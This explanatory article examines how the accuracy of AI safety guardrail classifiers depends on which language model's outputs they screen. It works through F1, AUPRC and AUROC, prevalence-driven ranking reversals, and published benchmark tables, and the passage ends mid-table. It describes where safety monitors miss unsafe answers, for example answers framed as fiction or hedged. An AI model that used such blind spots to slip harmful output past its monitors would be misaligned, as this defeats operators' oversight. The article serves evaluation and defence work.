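# How guardrail classifier accuracy varies across the language models whose outputs they screen

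## What does an output guardrail do, and why might its accuracy depend on the model it screens?

An output guardrail is a classifier that reads a large language model's answer and labels it safe or unsafe before the user sees it. Companies that run chatbots use guardrails because people find phrasings, known as jailbreaks, that get past a model's training to refuse harmful requests. When the guardrail labels an answer unsafe, the service can withhold it. Most current guardrails are themselves language models, and developers usually choose among them by comparing scores on sets of labelled answers. A few particular models wrote those answers, but the model a developer deploys the guardrail on may write, refuse and fail differently.

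A user sends a prompt x to a subject model M, the language model whose outputs the guardrail screens. M returns a response y, usually with some randomness, so the same prompt can yield different responses. The guardrail g takes the pair (x, y) and returns "safe" or "unsafe". To score g, researchers compare its verdicts with reference labels, which they treat as correct. These labels come from human annotators or stronger models. Recall is the share of unsafe responses that the guardrail flags, and the false positive rate is the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags.

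*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) formalizes this set-up. It calls a guard "sound" if it blocks every forbidden output of a given generator (100% recall) and "permissive" if it passes every permitted one (a false positive rate of zero). Both definitions apply to a particular generator, so a guard could make no errors on one model's outputs and many on another's, because the second model produces text that the first never does.

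### Prompts, responses and safety judges

The approach dates from December 2023, when *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani et al., 2023) presented a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that Meta had fine-tuned to moderate conversations. Existing moderation services, such as OpenAI's and Google's Perspective, did not distinguish between the risk in a user's request and the risk in a model's answer. Llama Guard split these into two tasks, prompt classification and response classification, and developers could switch between them by changing a few words in the model's instructions.

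The split matters because a safe prompt can get an unsafe response. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the model tells the user to go to the zoo and steal one. In safety testing, it is more common for the prompt to ask for something harmful and the model to decline. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 1,993 prompts to four models and found that 57% of the prompts were unsafe, but only 45% of the final responses they kept were.

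A guardrail's accuracy can depend on the model it screens only when it classifies responses, because the prompts are the same whichever model receives them. Comparisons that use only prompts, such as the test of 14 open guardrails in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026), therefore cannot show whether a guardrail classifies one model's answers more accurately than another's. According to Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* model card, filtering outputs also gives the model a chance to answer an unsafe prompt safely, whereas filtering inputs stops the exchange before the model responds.

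Classifying a response is not fully separate from classifying its prompt, because a response classifier needs the prompt as context. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* page tells developers to supply both. But the prompt can affect the result more than the response does. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, gave three generations of Llama Guard a blank response, which contains nothing unsafe, after 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts. With safe prompts, the average probability of "safe" was 62% to 63% in all three. With unsafe prompts, it fell to 29% for the first version, 21.5% for the second and 16.4% for the third. A guardrail that relies on the prompt this way risks flagging polite refusals, and how much this reduces its accuracy depends on how often the subject model refuses.

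Researchers also use these classifiers as safety judges, which count a model's unsafe answers in a safety test rather than block them. The HarmBench classifiers, for instance, are designed to decide whether a jailbreak succeeded, and *SalamahBench* (2026) uses Alibaba's Qwen3Guard to score the safety of Arabic language models. Uneven accuracy across the models being tested is arguably worse for a judge than low accuracy, because a judge is meant to compare those models. If it misses more of one model's unsafe answers than another's, the first model looks safer than it is.

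### From a verdict to a score

A language model works by assigning a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Inan and colleagues exploited this. They trained Llama Guard to begin its output with either "safe" or "unsafe", each a single token in its vocabulary, so that the probability of that first token doubles as a score. Some probability always leaks to irrelevant tokens, so Liu and colleagues renormalise over the two that count:

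s(x, y) = p(unsafe) / (p(safe) + p(unsafe))

Suppose the guardrail gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.57 and "safe" 0.21, with the remaining 0.22 spread over other tokens. The score is 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.21), or about 0.73. The developer compares this score with a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5 the guardrail flags the response, and at 0.8 it lets the response through.

The threshold is often implicit. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *llama guard* describes a wrapper that checks whether the generated text contains the word "unsafe". If the guardrail always outputs its more likely verdict, this amounts to a threshold of 0.5. Other developers set the threshold deliberately. Alibaba-AAIG's *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) uses 0.5 for prompts and 0.8 for responses in its evaluation. The first token it outputs names a risk category, and an operator can set a separate threshold for each category.

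Most guardrails in use in 2026 follow some version of this pattern. The table lists several that Wu and colleagues tested, each in its largest version, with the original Llama Guard for comparison. The last column gives the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged responses that are actually unsafe.

| Guardrail | Maker | Built on | Parameters | F1 on final responses in TRACE (%) |
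|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | Alibaba | Qwen3 | 8B | 86.1 |
| PolyGuard | Carnegie Mellon and Ai2 | Qwen2.5 | 8B | 84.2 |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | Qwen3 | 8B | 83.6 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | GPT-OSS | 20B | 81.4 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | NVIDIA | Llama 3.1 | 8B | 80.8 |
| WildGuard | Ai2 | Mistral | 7B | 69.9 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | Llama 4 | 12B | 62.9 |
| ShieldGemma | Google | Gemma 2 | 9B | 57.9 |
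| Llama Guard (2023) | Meta | Llama 2 | 7B | 34.7 |

The ranking may favor the leader, YuFeng-XGuard, because TRACE takes its unsafe prompts from S-Eval, a dataset that was also a foundation of YuFeng-XGuard's training data. Newer guardrails include NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, a 4-billion-parameter model that OpenRouter's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* (2026) page dates to June. Some guardrails don't use the first-token design. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) introduces LLaDA-Guard, which derives its score from how well a model can reconstruct the text under each of the two labels.

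A guardrail may also score higher on responses from the same model that wrote its training data. Llama Guard, an early guardrail, was tested on such responses. Inan and colleagues had one of Meta's internal Llama checkpoints write the responses in their dataset, then split the dataset at random into training and test parts. On the test responses, Llama Guard scored 0.953 by AUPRC, a measure that summarises precision and recall over all thresholds, against 0.769 for OpenAI's moderation service. Part of that gap reflects Meta's own safety policy, which OpenAI's service had not been trained on. Because the same checkpoint wrote both the training and test responses, the result could not show how accurate Llama Guard would be on any other model's outputs.

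### What changes when the subject model changes

Changing the screened model M while keeping the prompts and the guardrail fixed can alter the test data in three ways. An invented prompt, in which a user asks how to get onto a neighbour's wifi without the password, illustrates all three.

The first is the share of unsafe responses, or prevalence. Model A declines, while Model B names a program and lists the commands. Over a thousand prompts of this sort, A might give 20 unsafe answers and B 300. Even if the guardrail caught the same fraction of unsafe answers from each model and wrongly flagged the same fraction of safe ones, its precision would be lower on A, because A gives fewer unsafe answers to find and more safe ones to flag by mistake. F1 and AUPRC would also be lower on A because both depend on precision.

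The wording and form of the responses can also change while prevalence stays the same. Suppose both models now answer safely. A says in one sentence that it cannot help. B writes four paragraphs on why unauthorised access is illegal, how router passwords work, and how to ask a neighbour for a guest login. Both answers have the reference label "safe", but B's contains many words that also appear in hacking instructions, and a guardrail whose safe training examples were mostly short refusals may flag it. Unsafe answers vary too, since a model can give the commands as a numbered list or as a character's dialogue in a story. There is some evidence that form itself affects accuracy. Wu and colleagues also had guardrails judge the models' reasoning traces, the text that precedes the final answer, and 18 guardrails averaged an F1 of 66.3% on the traces and 70.5% on the final responses. The same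 models wrote both kinds of text for the same prompts, and prevalence was nearly equal (46% and 45%).

Finally, one model may produce more borderline cases than another. Suppose Model A's response states only that short passwords are easy to guess, while Model B's also names a password-guessing program but gives no instructions. If the policy forbids help with unauthorised access, careful annotators will disagree about whether naming the program counts as help, so whether the guardrail made an error depends partly on who wrote the reference label. Some guardrails have a separate label for borderline cases. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) adds a third label, "controversial", which an operator can count as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). *SafeAtlas Guard 4B* has five ordered labels, with "boundary uncertain" in the middle.

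How these cases are counted can decide a comparison between guardrails. Harsh and colleagues counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" verdicts as unsafe, and it ranked first of 14 guardrails with a recall of 84%. If they had counted those verdicts as safe, it would have ranked tenth with a recall of 47%. They tested prompts, but the same problem applies to outputs, and it would presumably be worse with a subject model that hedges a lot.

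An experiment in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* shows all of this changing at once. The Qwen Team started with a small model, Qwen3-4B, and made two new versions by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for some outputs over others. One version was rewarded only for responses that Qwen3Guard classified as safe. The other was also rewarded for helpfulness and penalized for refusing. The team then gave all three models the same test prompts and judged the responses with WildGuard and a large general-purpose Qwen model. They did not use Qwen3Guard as a judge because the new versions had been trained using its verdicts. With the models' reasoning mode off, the results were as follows:

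| Subject model | Safe, according to WildGuard (%) | Safe, according to the large Qwen model (%) | Refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-4B | 64.7 | 47.5 | 12.9 |
| Rewarded for safety only | 100.0 | 99.7 | 96.6 |
| Rewarded for safety and helpfulness | 98.1 | 86.5 | 5.3 |

By WildGuard's count, the prevalence of unsafe responses drops from about 35% in the original model to zero in one retrained version and 2% in the other. One version's safe answers are almost all refusals, while the other's are almost all substantive. The two judges agree almost perfectly on the version that refuses, but they must disagree on at least 11.6% of responses from the helpful version and at least 17.2% from the original model. Without human labels, we can't tell which judge was right, or how much of the disagreement comes from ambiguity and how much from error. But at least one judge must have been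 less accurate on the helpful version than on the one that refuses.

### Scores and rankings

A guardrail's score may change when the subject model changes. Whether the ranking of guardrails also changes is a separate question, because the better of two guardrails on one model's responses may or may not be the better one on another's.

A score can move a long way without disturbing the ranking. As a rough sketch, split the score S of guardrail g on subject model M into three parts:

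S(g, M) = q(g) + d(M) + r(g, M)

Here q is the general quality of the guardrail, d is how easy M's responses are for guardrails in general, and r is the remainder, which is specific to this guardrail on this model. When a developer compares two guardrails on the same subject model, d appears in both scores and cancels. Suppose one guardrail has a recall of 90% and another has 80%. If a new subject model embeds its unsafe content in fiction and both recalls drop by 15 points, to 75% and 65%, the first guardrail still ranks higher.

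The ranking of two guardrails flips only when the weaker one's advantage in r is larger than the gap in q. A small advantage can reverse the order of guardrails one point apart, but if they are twenty points apart, the new model would have to suit the weaker one far better. A developer choosing between guardrails can accept falling scores if the ranking holds, but an operator estimating how many unsafe answers will reach users needs the score on the model that is actually running.

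## What do F1 and AUPRC measure, and can they reverse a ranking on their own?

F1 and AUPRC both depend on prevalence, the share of responses that are unsafe. If prevalence changes with the subject model, one guardrail can overtake another even if their error rates stay the same. Such reversals are easy to produce with F1, but with AUPRC they require a particular relationship between the two guardrails.

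### Four counts and the scores they give

Take 10,000 responses from one subject model, 2,843 of them unsafe. A guardrail that catches 90% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones produces four counts, known together as a confusion matrix:

| | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses | 2,559 true positives (TP) | 284 false negatives (FN) |
| Safe responses | 716 false positives (FP) | 6,441 true negatives (TN) |

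All scores at a single threshold come from these counts. Below, r is recall, f is the false positive rate (FPR) and p is prevalence.

r = TP / (TP + FN) = 0.90

f = FP / (FP + TN) = 0.10

precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 0.78

F1 = 2 × precision × r / (precision + r) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 0.84

Recall is a share of the unsafe responses only, and the FPR is a share of the safe responses only. If a subject model gave twice as many unsafe answers of the same kind, neither would change. Precision depends on both groups, because its denominator adds the unsafe responses that the guardrail caught to the safe responses that it flagged by mistake. F1 also depends on both, because it is calculated from precision and recall.

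To see how much this matters, write the counts in terms of r, f and p. Out of N responses, pN are unsafe and (1 − p)N are safe. So TP = rpN, FN = (1 − r)pN and FP = f(1 − p)N. Putting these into the formula for F1, N cancels:

F1 = 2rp / (2rp + f(1 − p) + (1 − r)p) = 2rp / (p + rp + f(1 − p))

*Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021) gives an equivalent formula in the vocabulary of medical testing, where recall is "sensitivity" and 1 − f is "specificity". Dividing top and bottom by p gives a version that is easier to read, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses it to show the same dependence:

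F1 = 2r / (1 + r + fk), where k = (1 − p) / p

Here k is the number of safe responses for every unsafe one. Because k multiplies only the FPR, F1 falls as unsafe responses become rarer, and it falls faster for a guardrail with a high FPR. A guardrail that flags every response has r = f = 1 and an F1 of 2p / (1 + p), which is 0.44 at a prevalence of 28% and 0.20 at 11%.

Lowering the share of unsafe prompts barely changes the F1 of a guardrail with almost no false positives. In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on Taiwanese prompts and compared it with the original on a test set where 20% of prompts were unsafe. The fine-tuned version had a recall of 94.0%, an FPR of 0.2% and an F1 of 0.965, while the original had a recall of 56.4%, an FPR of 2.6% and an F1 of 0.676. Only 7.18% of prompts in their full dataset were unsafe. At that prevalence, the formula gives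 an F1 of 0.956 for the fine-tuned version, a drop of about 0.01, and 0.594 for the original, a drop of about 0.08.

### A reversal with fixed error rates

Call the guardrail in the confusion matrix A, with r = 0.90 and f = 0.10. Guardrail B flags less: it has r = 0.70 and f = 0.02. Both are invented, but the two prevalences are real. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, had several models answer the same 9,415 Chinese queries, and 28.43% of Kimi-K2.5's answers were unsafe against 11.06% of Qwen3.5-397B's. Suppose each guardrail has the same recall and FPR on both models. For every 10,000 responses:

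| | A on Kimi-K2.5 | B on Kimi-K2.5 | A on Qwen3.5 | B on Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses caught | 2,559 | 1,990 | 995 | 774 |
| Unsafe responses missed | 284 | 853 | 111 | 332 |
| Safe responses flagged | 716 | 143 | 889 | 178 |
| Precision | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| F1 | **0.84** | 0.80 | 0.67 | **0.75** |

A leads B by about four points on Kimi-K2.5 but trails it by about nine on Qwen3.5. Nearly half of A's flags on Qwen3.5 are wrong. B's precision also falls, but much less.

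The shorter formula gives A an F1 of 1.8 / (1.9 + 0.1k) and B an F1 of 1.4 / (1.7 + 0.02k). These are equal when 3.06 + 0.036k = 2.66 + 0.14k, which gives k = 3.85, or a prevalence of 20.6%. A has the higher F1 above that prevalence and the lower F1 below it.

Pooling the two models' answers would hide these differences. A test set with equal numbers of answers from each model would have a prevalence of 19.7%, and guardrail A would have an F1 of 0.780 and B an F1 of 0.786. A developer who saw only the pooled scores would conclude that the guardrails are about equally good, though on either model alone one of them is clearly ahead by F1.

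More generally, suppose guardrail 1 has the higher recall. It has the higher F1 when

k < (r₁ − r₂) / (r₂f₁ − r₁f₂)

provided that the denominator is positive. If it is zero or negative, guardrail 1 leads at every prevalence. That is always so when guardrail 1 has the higher recall and an FPR no higher than its rival's, so a guardrail that is better on both error rates can't lose its lead this way. A reversal needs a trade-off, with one guardrail catching more and the other raising proportionately fewer false alarms.

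Such trade-offs are common because changing a single guardrail's threshold creates one. A and B could be the same classifier, with B's threshold set higher. Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes, for example, differ only in how they count "controversial" verdicts. On the responses to Yang and colleagues' adversarial queries, strict mode had a recall of 60.17% and an FPR of 14.93%, while loose mode had 45.40% and 6.81%. If those rates are held fixed, the formula gives strict mode the higher F1 at Kimi-K2.5's prevalence (0.61 to 0.56) and loose mode the higher F1 at Qwen3.5's (0.45 to 0.43). A reversal in F1 is therefore not, on its own, evidence that one guardrail is better at recognising a given model's unsafe answers.

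*On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (Brabec, Komárek and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about classifiers in general, with computer security as one of its examples. It recommends plotting F1 against prevalence instead of tabulating one value, partly because an author who reports a single prevalence could choose one that favors the method being promoted.

### AUPRC and its chance level

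AUPRC avoids the choice of threshold, though not the dependence on prevalence. To calculate it, a researcher starts with a threshold so high that the guardrail flags nothing, lowers it step by step, and records recall and precision at each step. Plotting precision against recall gives a curve, and AUPRC is the area under it. If f(r) is the FPR at the threshold where recall equals r, then

AUPRC = ∫₀¹ rp / (rp + f(r)(1 − p)) dr

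AUPRC integrates precision, so it still depends on p. AUROC comes from the same sweep of thresholds, but its curve plots recall against the FPR. The area under that curve is 1 − ∫₀¹ f(r) dr, which does not contain p. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one.

A guardrail that scores responses at random has f(r) = r, so its precision at every threshold and its AUPRC both equal p. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for medical image analysis, points out that this chance level varies between datasets. For guardrails, it varies between subject models and is 0.28 on Kimi-K2.5 and 0.11 on Qwen3.5. The chance level of AUROC is 0.5 on both.

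A hypothetical guardrail, C, has an FPR that is always a quarter of its recall, so it catches every unsafe response once its FPR reaches 25%. Its AUROC is 0.875 on any model where that relationship holds. Its precision is p / (p + 0.25(1 − p)) at every threshold, where p is the share of the model's responses that are unsafe, so its AUPRC is 0.61 on Kimi-K2.5 and 0.33 on Qwen3.5. The guardrail separates safe from unsafe responses equally well on both models, so the lower AUPRC doesn't show that it failed to transfer to Qwen3.5.

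Published scores may show the same effect. On ToxicChat, a dataset of real user prompts, Inan and colleagues reported an AUPRC of 0.626 for Llama Guard, 0.588 for OpenAI's moderation service and 0.532 for Google's Perspective. *RigorLLM* (Yuan, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.798, 0.716 and 0.636 for the same three on a sample of 1,000 ToxicChat prompts. In that sample, 22.3% of the prompts were toxic, about three times the 7.18% in Chu and colleagues' data, which they suggest is close to ToxicChat's overall rate. A higher prevalence would raise all three scores, though other differences between the two studies could also have contributed. The three classifiers rank in the same order in both studies.

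AUPRC can also depend on how the area is calculated. Joining two distant points on a precision-recall curve with a straight line overstates the area, because precision does not change linearly between them. In an extreme example from *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006), a straight line gave an area of 0.50 when the correct area was 0.031. The error is small when a guardrail's scores are well spread out, but may be larger when it gives many responses almost the same score.

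### When AUPRC can reverse a ranking

One curve dominates another if it is at least as high everywhere. Davis and Goadrich also proved that, for a fixed number of positive and negative examples, one guardrail's ROC curve (the plot of recall against FPR) dominates another's if and only if its precision-recall curve does. The guardrail with the dominant ROC curve therefore can't have the lower AUPRC.

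This follows from the formula for precision, rp / (rp + f(1 − p)). If two guardrails have the same recall, the one with the lower FPR has the higher precision at any prevalence p. A guardrail with the lower FPR at every recall therefore has the higher precision at every recall, and so the larger AUPRC. Since ROC curves do not depend on prevalence, that guardrail has the higher AUPRC at every prevalence. A change in prevalence can reverse an AUPRC ranking only if the ROC curves cross.

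Crossing curves make a reversal possible but do not guarantee one. The ranking of C and another guardrail, D, does reverse between the two prevalences above. D gives the most blatant 30% of unsafe responses higher scores than any safe response, and scores all other responses at random.

| | AUROC | AUPRC on Kimi-K2.5 | AUPRC on Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail C | **0.875** | **0.61** | 0.33 |
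| Guardrail D | 0.650 | 0.58 | **0.43** |
| Random scores | 0.500 | 0.28 | 0.11 |

C has the higher AUPRC on Kimi-K2.5 and D has the higher AUPRC on Qwen3.5, although each classifier's ROC curve is the same in both columns. When unsafe answers are rare, C's false positives far outnumber its correct flags at every threshold, while D can still catch 30% of the unsafe answers without any false positives. Brabec and colleagues found a similar reversal between prevalences of 10% and 0.1%, and remarked that it may surprise people more than the reversal in F1 because AUPRC covers all thresholds.

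C and D also show that AUROC and AUPRC can rank classifiers differently on a single test set. Davis and Goadrich give a more extreme example, with 20 positive examples and 2,000 negative ones. One curve has an AUROC of 0.813 and an AUPRC of 0.514, while the other has an AUROC of 0.875 and an AUPRC of 0.038. *Resolving power* (2023) explains that when curves cross and the two measures rank the classifiers differently, AUPRC is generally higher for the classifier that does better at low FPRs.

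Switching to AUROC would remove the effect of prevalence, but AUROC can hide a high proportion of false alarms when unsafe responses are rare. In a simulation with few positive examples, *Metrics reloaded* shows a classifier with an AUROC of 0.95 and an average precision (a common estimate of AUPRC) of 0.32. An FPR of 5% looks small on an ROC curve, but if one response in a hundred is unsafe, it means about five false alarms for every unsafe response. AUROC also gives the same weight to thresholds with an FPR of 60%, which no operator would use, as to those with an FPR of 1%.

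### Which score should a guardrail table report?

Guardrail developers have not agreed on which measure to use. Inan and colleagues used AUPRC for Llama Guard, following earlier work at OpenAI. They said it focuses on the unsafe class and on the trade-off between precision and recall, and helps in selecting a threshold for a particular use. The precision-recall curve does help in selecting a threshold, but the area under it does not show which one to pick. Chu and colleagues added AUPRC to their other measures because it does not depend on any one threshold.

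GuardBench, a benchmark that combines 40 safety datasets, reports F1 instead of AUPRC. The GuardBench paper rejected AUPRC after finding that the metric overemphasises precision at the expense of recall and so hides important differences between guardrails.

Guardrail D illustrates their complaint. AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall, including low ones at which a guardrail misses most unsafe answers. On Qwen3.5, D has a higher AUPRC than C, but only because of its performance on the easiest 30% of unsafe answers. To catch 90% of all unsafe answers, D would have to flag 86% of the safe ones, while C would have to flag 22.5%. C is clearly the better choice for an operator who wants high recall.

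F1 can reflect the choice of threshold more than the quality of the guardrail. On Llama Guard's own test responses, OpenAI's moderation service had a precision of 0.874 but a recall of only 0.329 at a threshold of 0.5. Its F1 was 0.478, against an AUPRC of 0.769. The service ranked the responses fairly well, but 0.5 was too high a threshold for that test. The choice of metric can also change how guardrails rank. In Yuan and colleagues' ToxicChat results, OpenAI's service scored higher than Perspective on AUPRC (0.716 to 0.636) but lower on F1 (0.221 to 0.267). For an operator who will run the guardrail at its default threshold, F1 at that threshold describes the performance to expect, but the precision-recall curve is more informative for someone who can tune the threshold.

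Another practical obstacle to using AUPRC is that some guardrails expose no probability. Yuan and colleagues could not report it for NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit whose moderation check returned only yes or no. Inan and colleagues had the same problem with GPT-4 and with Microsoft's Azure service, which returned a severity level from 0 to 6. In an appendix, they compared both with Llama Guard by precision, recall and F1 instead. Benchmarks can calculate these three metrics for such guardrails because they need only the verdicts.

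Even where probabilities exist, researchers turn them into scores differently. Liu and colleagues divide the probability of "unsafe" by the total for "safe" and "unsafe". Chu and colleagues take the probability of whichever verdict the guardrail gives, and subtract it from 1 if the verdict is "safe". Suppose the guardrail gives "safe" 0.57 and "unsafe" 0.21 on one response, with the rest on other tokens, and 0.62 and 0.38 on a second. Liu and colleagues' method scores the responses 0.27 and 0.38, while Chu and colleagues' scores them 0.43 and 0.38. The two methods rank the responses in opposite orders, which can change AUPRC because it depends only on the order. This should rarely matter for a guardrail that puts nearly all its probability on the two verdicts.

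### What prevalence-free scores leave out

Reporting recall and the FPR separately avoids the effect of prevalence, but it doesn't always show which guardrail is better, because one may have higher recall and another a lower FPR. Harsh and colleagues argue that recall should take priority because missing harmful content is worse than a false alarm. Chu and colleagues emphasise the FPR because, in their experience of running guardrails, false positives annoy users and raise maintenance costs. Recall alone can't determine which guardrail is better, since one that flags everything scores 100%.

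*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining the two rates without using prevalence. Youden's J is r − f, and balanced accuracy is (J + 1) / 2, so both rank guardrails in the same order. Guardrail A has a balanced accuracy of 0.90 and B has 0.84 on both Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3.5.

Their argument concerns safety judges, the classifiers that count unsafe answers in a test. If a fraction p of a model's answers are truly unsafe, a judge flags a fraction rp + f(1 − p). When two models differ in true prevalence by Δ, their flagged rates differ by (r − f)Δ, or JΔ. With A as the judge, Kimi-K2.5 appears to give 32.7% unsafe answers and Qwen3.5 18.8%. That gap of 13.9 points is the true gap of 17.4 multiplied by A's J of 0.80. With B as the judge, the gap is 11.8 points. By this standard A is the better judge for comparing models, even though B has the higher F1 on Qwen3.5.

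Collot and colleagues report results for two real judges that show the same pattern. On 1,000 labelled responses, 8.3% of them violations, the first judge had a recall of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.15, and the second had a recall of 0.57 and an FPR of 0.08. The first had the higher balanced accuracy (0.81 vs. 0.75), but the second had the higher F1 (0.47 vs. 0.45, calculated from the published counts). By the formula above, the first judge would also have had the higher F1 if violations had made up more than about 11.5% of the set.

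They also simulated 100,000 contests among three judges. The judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the best at ranking the models in 75.2% of contests, compared with 61.7% for the judge with the highest F1. The simulation drew each judge's recall and FPR at random between 0 and 1, so many of the judges were far worse than any a laboratory would consider, and balanced accuracy's advantage could differ among good judges.

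A more serious limitation is that the algebra and the simulation assume a judge has the same recall and FPR on every model. If A's recall on Kimi-K2.5 were 50% and nothing else changed, A would flag 21.4% of Kimi-K2.5's answers as unsafe and 18.8% of Qwen3.5's. The measured gap would be 2.5 points instead of the true 17.4, and the error would not be apparent from A's high average J.

For an operator who blocks answers, the effect of prevalence on F1 partly reflects a real difference, because replacing B with A adds more false alarms per extra catch on the safer model. On Kimi-K2.5, the change would catch 569 more unsafe answers per 10,000 and wrongly block 573 more safe ones, about one for one. On Qwen3.5, the safer model, it would catch 221 more and wrongly block about 711 more, or 3.2 for each extra catch. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) similarly argues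 that whether AUPRC's dependence on prevalence is desirable depends on the context. F1 implicitly weighs missed unsafe answers against false alarms, but nobody chose that weighting for a particular product. An operator who thinks a missed unsafe answer is ten times as bad as a false alarm should prefer A on both models.

Another option is to keep F1 but always calculate it at the same prevalence. *Steering LLMs?* calls this calibrated F1, which uses the measured r and f but replaces the test set's prevalence with a reference value. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics and a Critical Reflection* (2024) describes the special case in which all classes have equal weight. A shared prevalence makes scores from different subject models comparable, but the value chosen then determines which classifier ranks higher when two are close. At 50%, A beats B by 0.90 to 0.81, and at 10%, B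 beats A by 0.74 to 0.64.

The recalculation also needs accurate error rates, and a low FPR is hard to measure. If a researcher estimates B's FPR of 2% from 500 safe responses, the estimate is based on about ten mistakes, and its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.8% to 3.2%. B's precision on Qwen3.5 could then be anywhere from 73% to 92%, even if its recall were known exactly. Brabec and colleagues therefore advise against discarding test data to match the prevalence expected in use. They recommend measuring both rates on enough data and then calculating precision for any prevalence of interest. This calculation works for a new subject model only if the guardrail has the same recall and FPR on the new model's answers as on the old model's.

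## Do guardrails keep their ranking when the subject model changes?

A guardrail that is much better than another usually stays ahead when the subject model changes, but guardrails of similar quality often swap places. The most direct evidence comes from an October 2024 paper on guardrail confidence by Liu and colleagues, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. It includes a table of F1 scores for nine guardrails on each of ten subject models. All the guardrails and subject models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are out of date, and the table is useful mainly for how they vary.

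### Nine guardrails on ten subject models

The responses come from HarmBench, a benchmark of jailbreak attacks. Its developers had people label 602 responses that various models gave under attack. Liu and colleagues grouped these by subject model and dropped the models with few responses, leaving 540 from ten models.

Three of the nine guardrails are successive versions of Meta's Llama Guard, and two are the stricter "Defensive" and looser "Permissive" versions of NVIDIA's Aegis-Guard. Liu and colleagues credit the two HarmBench classifiers (one built on Llama 2, one on Mistral) to the University of Illinois and the Center for AI Safety, and MD-Judge to Shanghai AI Lab. The ninth is WildGuard. The table gives F1 in percent and orders the subject models by how many responses each contributed.

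| Subject model | Responses | Llama Guard | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 | Aegis Defensive | Aegis Permissive | HarmBench-Llama | HarmBench-Mistral | MD-Judge | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 69 | 44.4 | 71.4 | 60.0 | 31.2 | 33.3 | 70.6 | 80.0 | 55.6 | 80.0 |
| Vicuna | 68 | 64.0 | 72.1 | 83.3 | 63.3 | 56.3 | 90.9 | 92.3 | 74.2 | 89.9 |
| Orca 2 | 65 | 62.7 | 80.6 | 82.2 | 65.8 | 72.7 | 86.2 | 84.8 | 76.9 | 84.8 |
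| Baichuan 2 | 64 | 57.8 | 77.8 | 73.8 | 60.3 | 57.6 | 89.7 | 84.4 | 75.4 | 82.0 |
| Qwen | 62 | 66.7 | 88.9 | 82.4 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 79.1 | 91.3 |
| Koala | 59 | 74.6 | 78.4 | 77.5 | 69.9 | 72.2 | 88.9 | 92.8 | 75.3 | 81.6 |
| Solar | 45 | 54.2 | 82.8 | 84.1 | 71.2 | 67.9 | 90.6 | 87.5 | 77.2 | 88.5 |
| OpenChat | 38 | 60.6 | 70.0 | 76.4 | 78.3 | 76.2 | 89.4 | 90.9 | 76.6 | 88.9 |
| Starling | 37 | 66.7 | 82.0 | 91.2 | 84.4 | 83.3 | 90.9 | 89.2 | 87.5 | 92.5 |
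| Zephyr | 33 | 72.7 | 78.4 | 87.7 | 89.3 | 80.8 | 94.5 | 94.5 | 92.6 | 94.5 |

Guardrail scores vary widely across subject models. Aegis Defensive's score varies by 58 points, from 31.2 on Llama 2 to 89.3 on Zephyr. WildGuard's score varies least, from 80.0 to 94.5. Eight of the nine guardrails score lowest on Llama 2. The exception, Llama Guard 2, scores 71.4 on Llama 2 and 70.0 on OpenChat.

Much of this variation is common to all the guardrails, so it doesn't affect their ranking. In the three-part split from the first section, differences in the guardrails' general quality account for 51% of the variance in F1, differences between subject models for 32%, and effects specific to each pairing of guardrail and subject model for 17%. Llama 2 alone contributes nearly two-thirds of the subject-model part. Some of the pair-specific part is sampling noise.

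Liu and colleagues conclude that the guardrails are inconsistent across subject models, and they suggest that training on a single model's responses is part of the cause. They did not measure how well the ten rankings agree. The variance shares above and the rank statistics below are new calculations from their published scores.

### How well do the rankings agree?

The table below illustrates the method with two subject models, Llama 2 and Zephyr. It ranks the guardrails on each model, and tied guardrails each get the average of the places they occupy.

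| Guardrail | F1 on Llama 2 | Rank | F1 on Zephyr | Rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench-Mistral | 80.0 | 1.5 | 94.5 | 2 | 0.25 |
| WildGuard | 80.0 | 1.5 | 94.5 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 71.4 | 3 | 78.4 | 8 | 25 |
| HarmBench-Llama | 70.6 | 4 | 94.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 60.0 | 5 | 87.7 | 6 | 1 |
| MD-Judge | 55.6 | 6 | 92.6 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama Guard | 44.4 | 7 | 72.7 | 9 | 4 |
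| Aegis Permissive | 33.3 | 8 | 80.8 | 7 | 1 |
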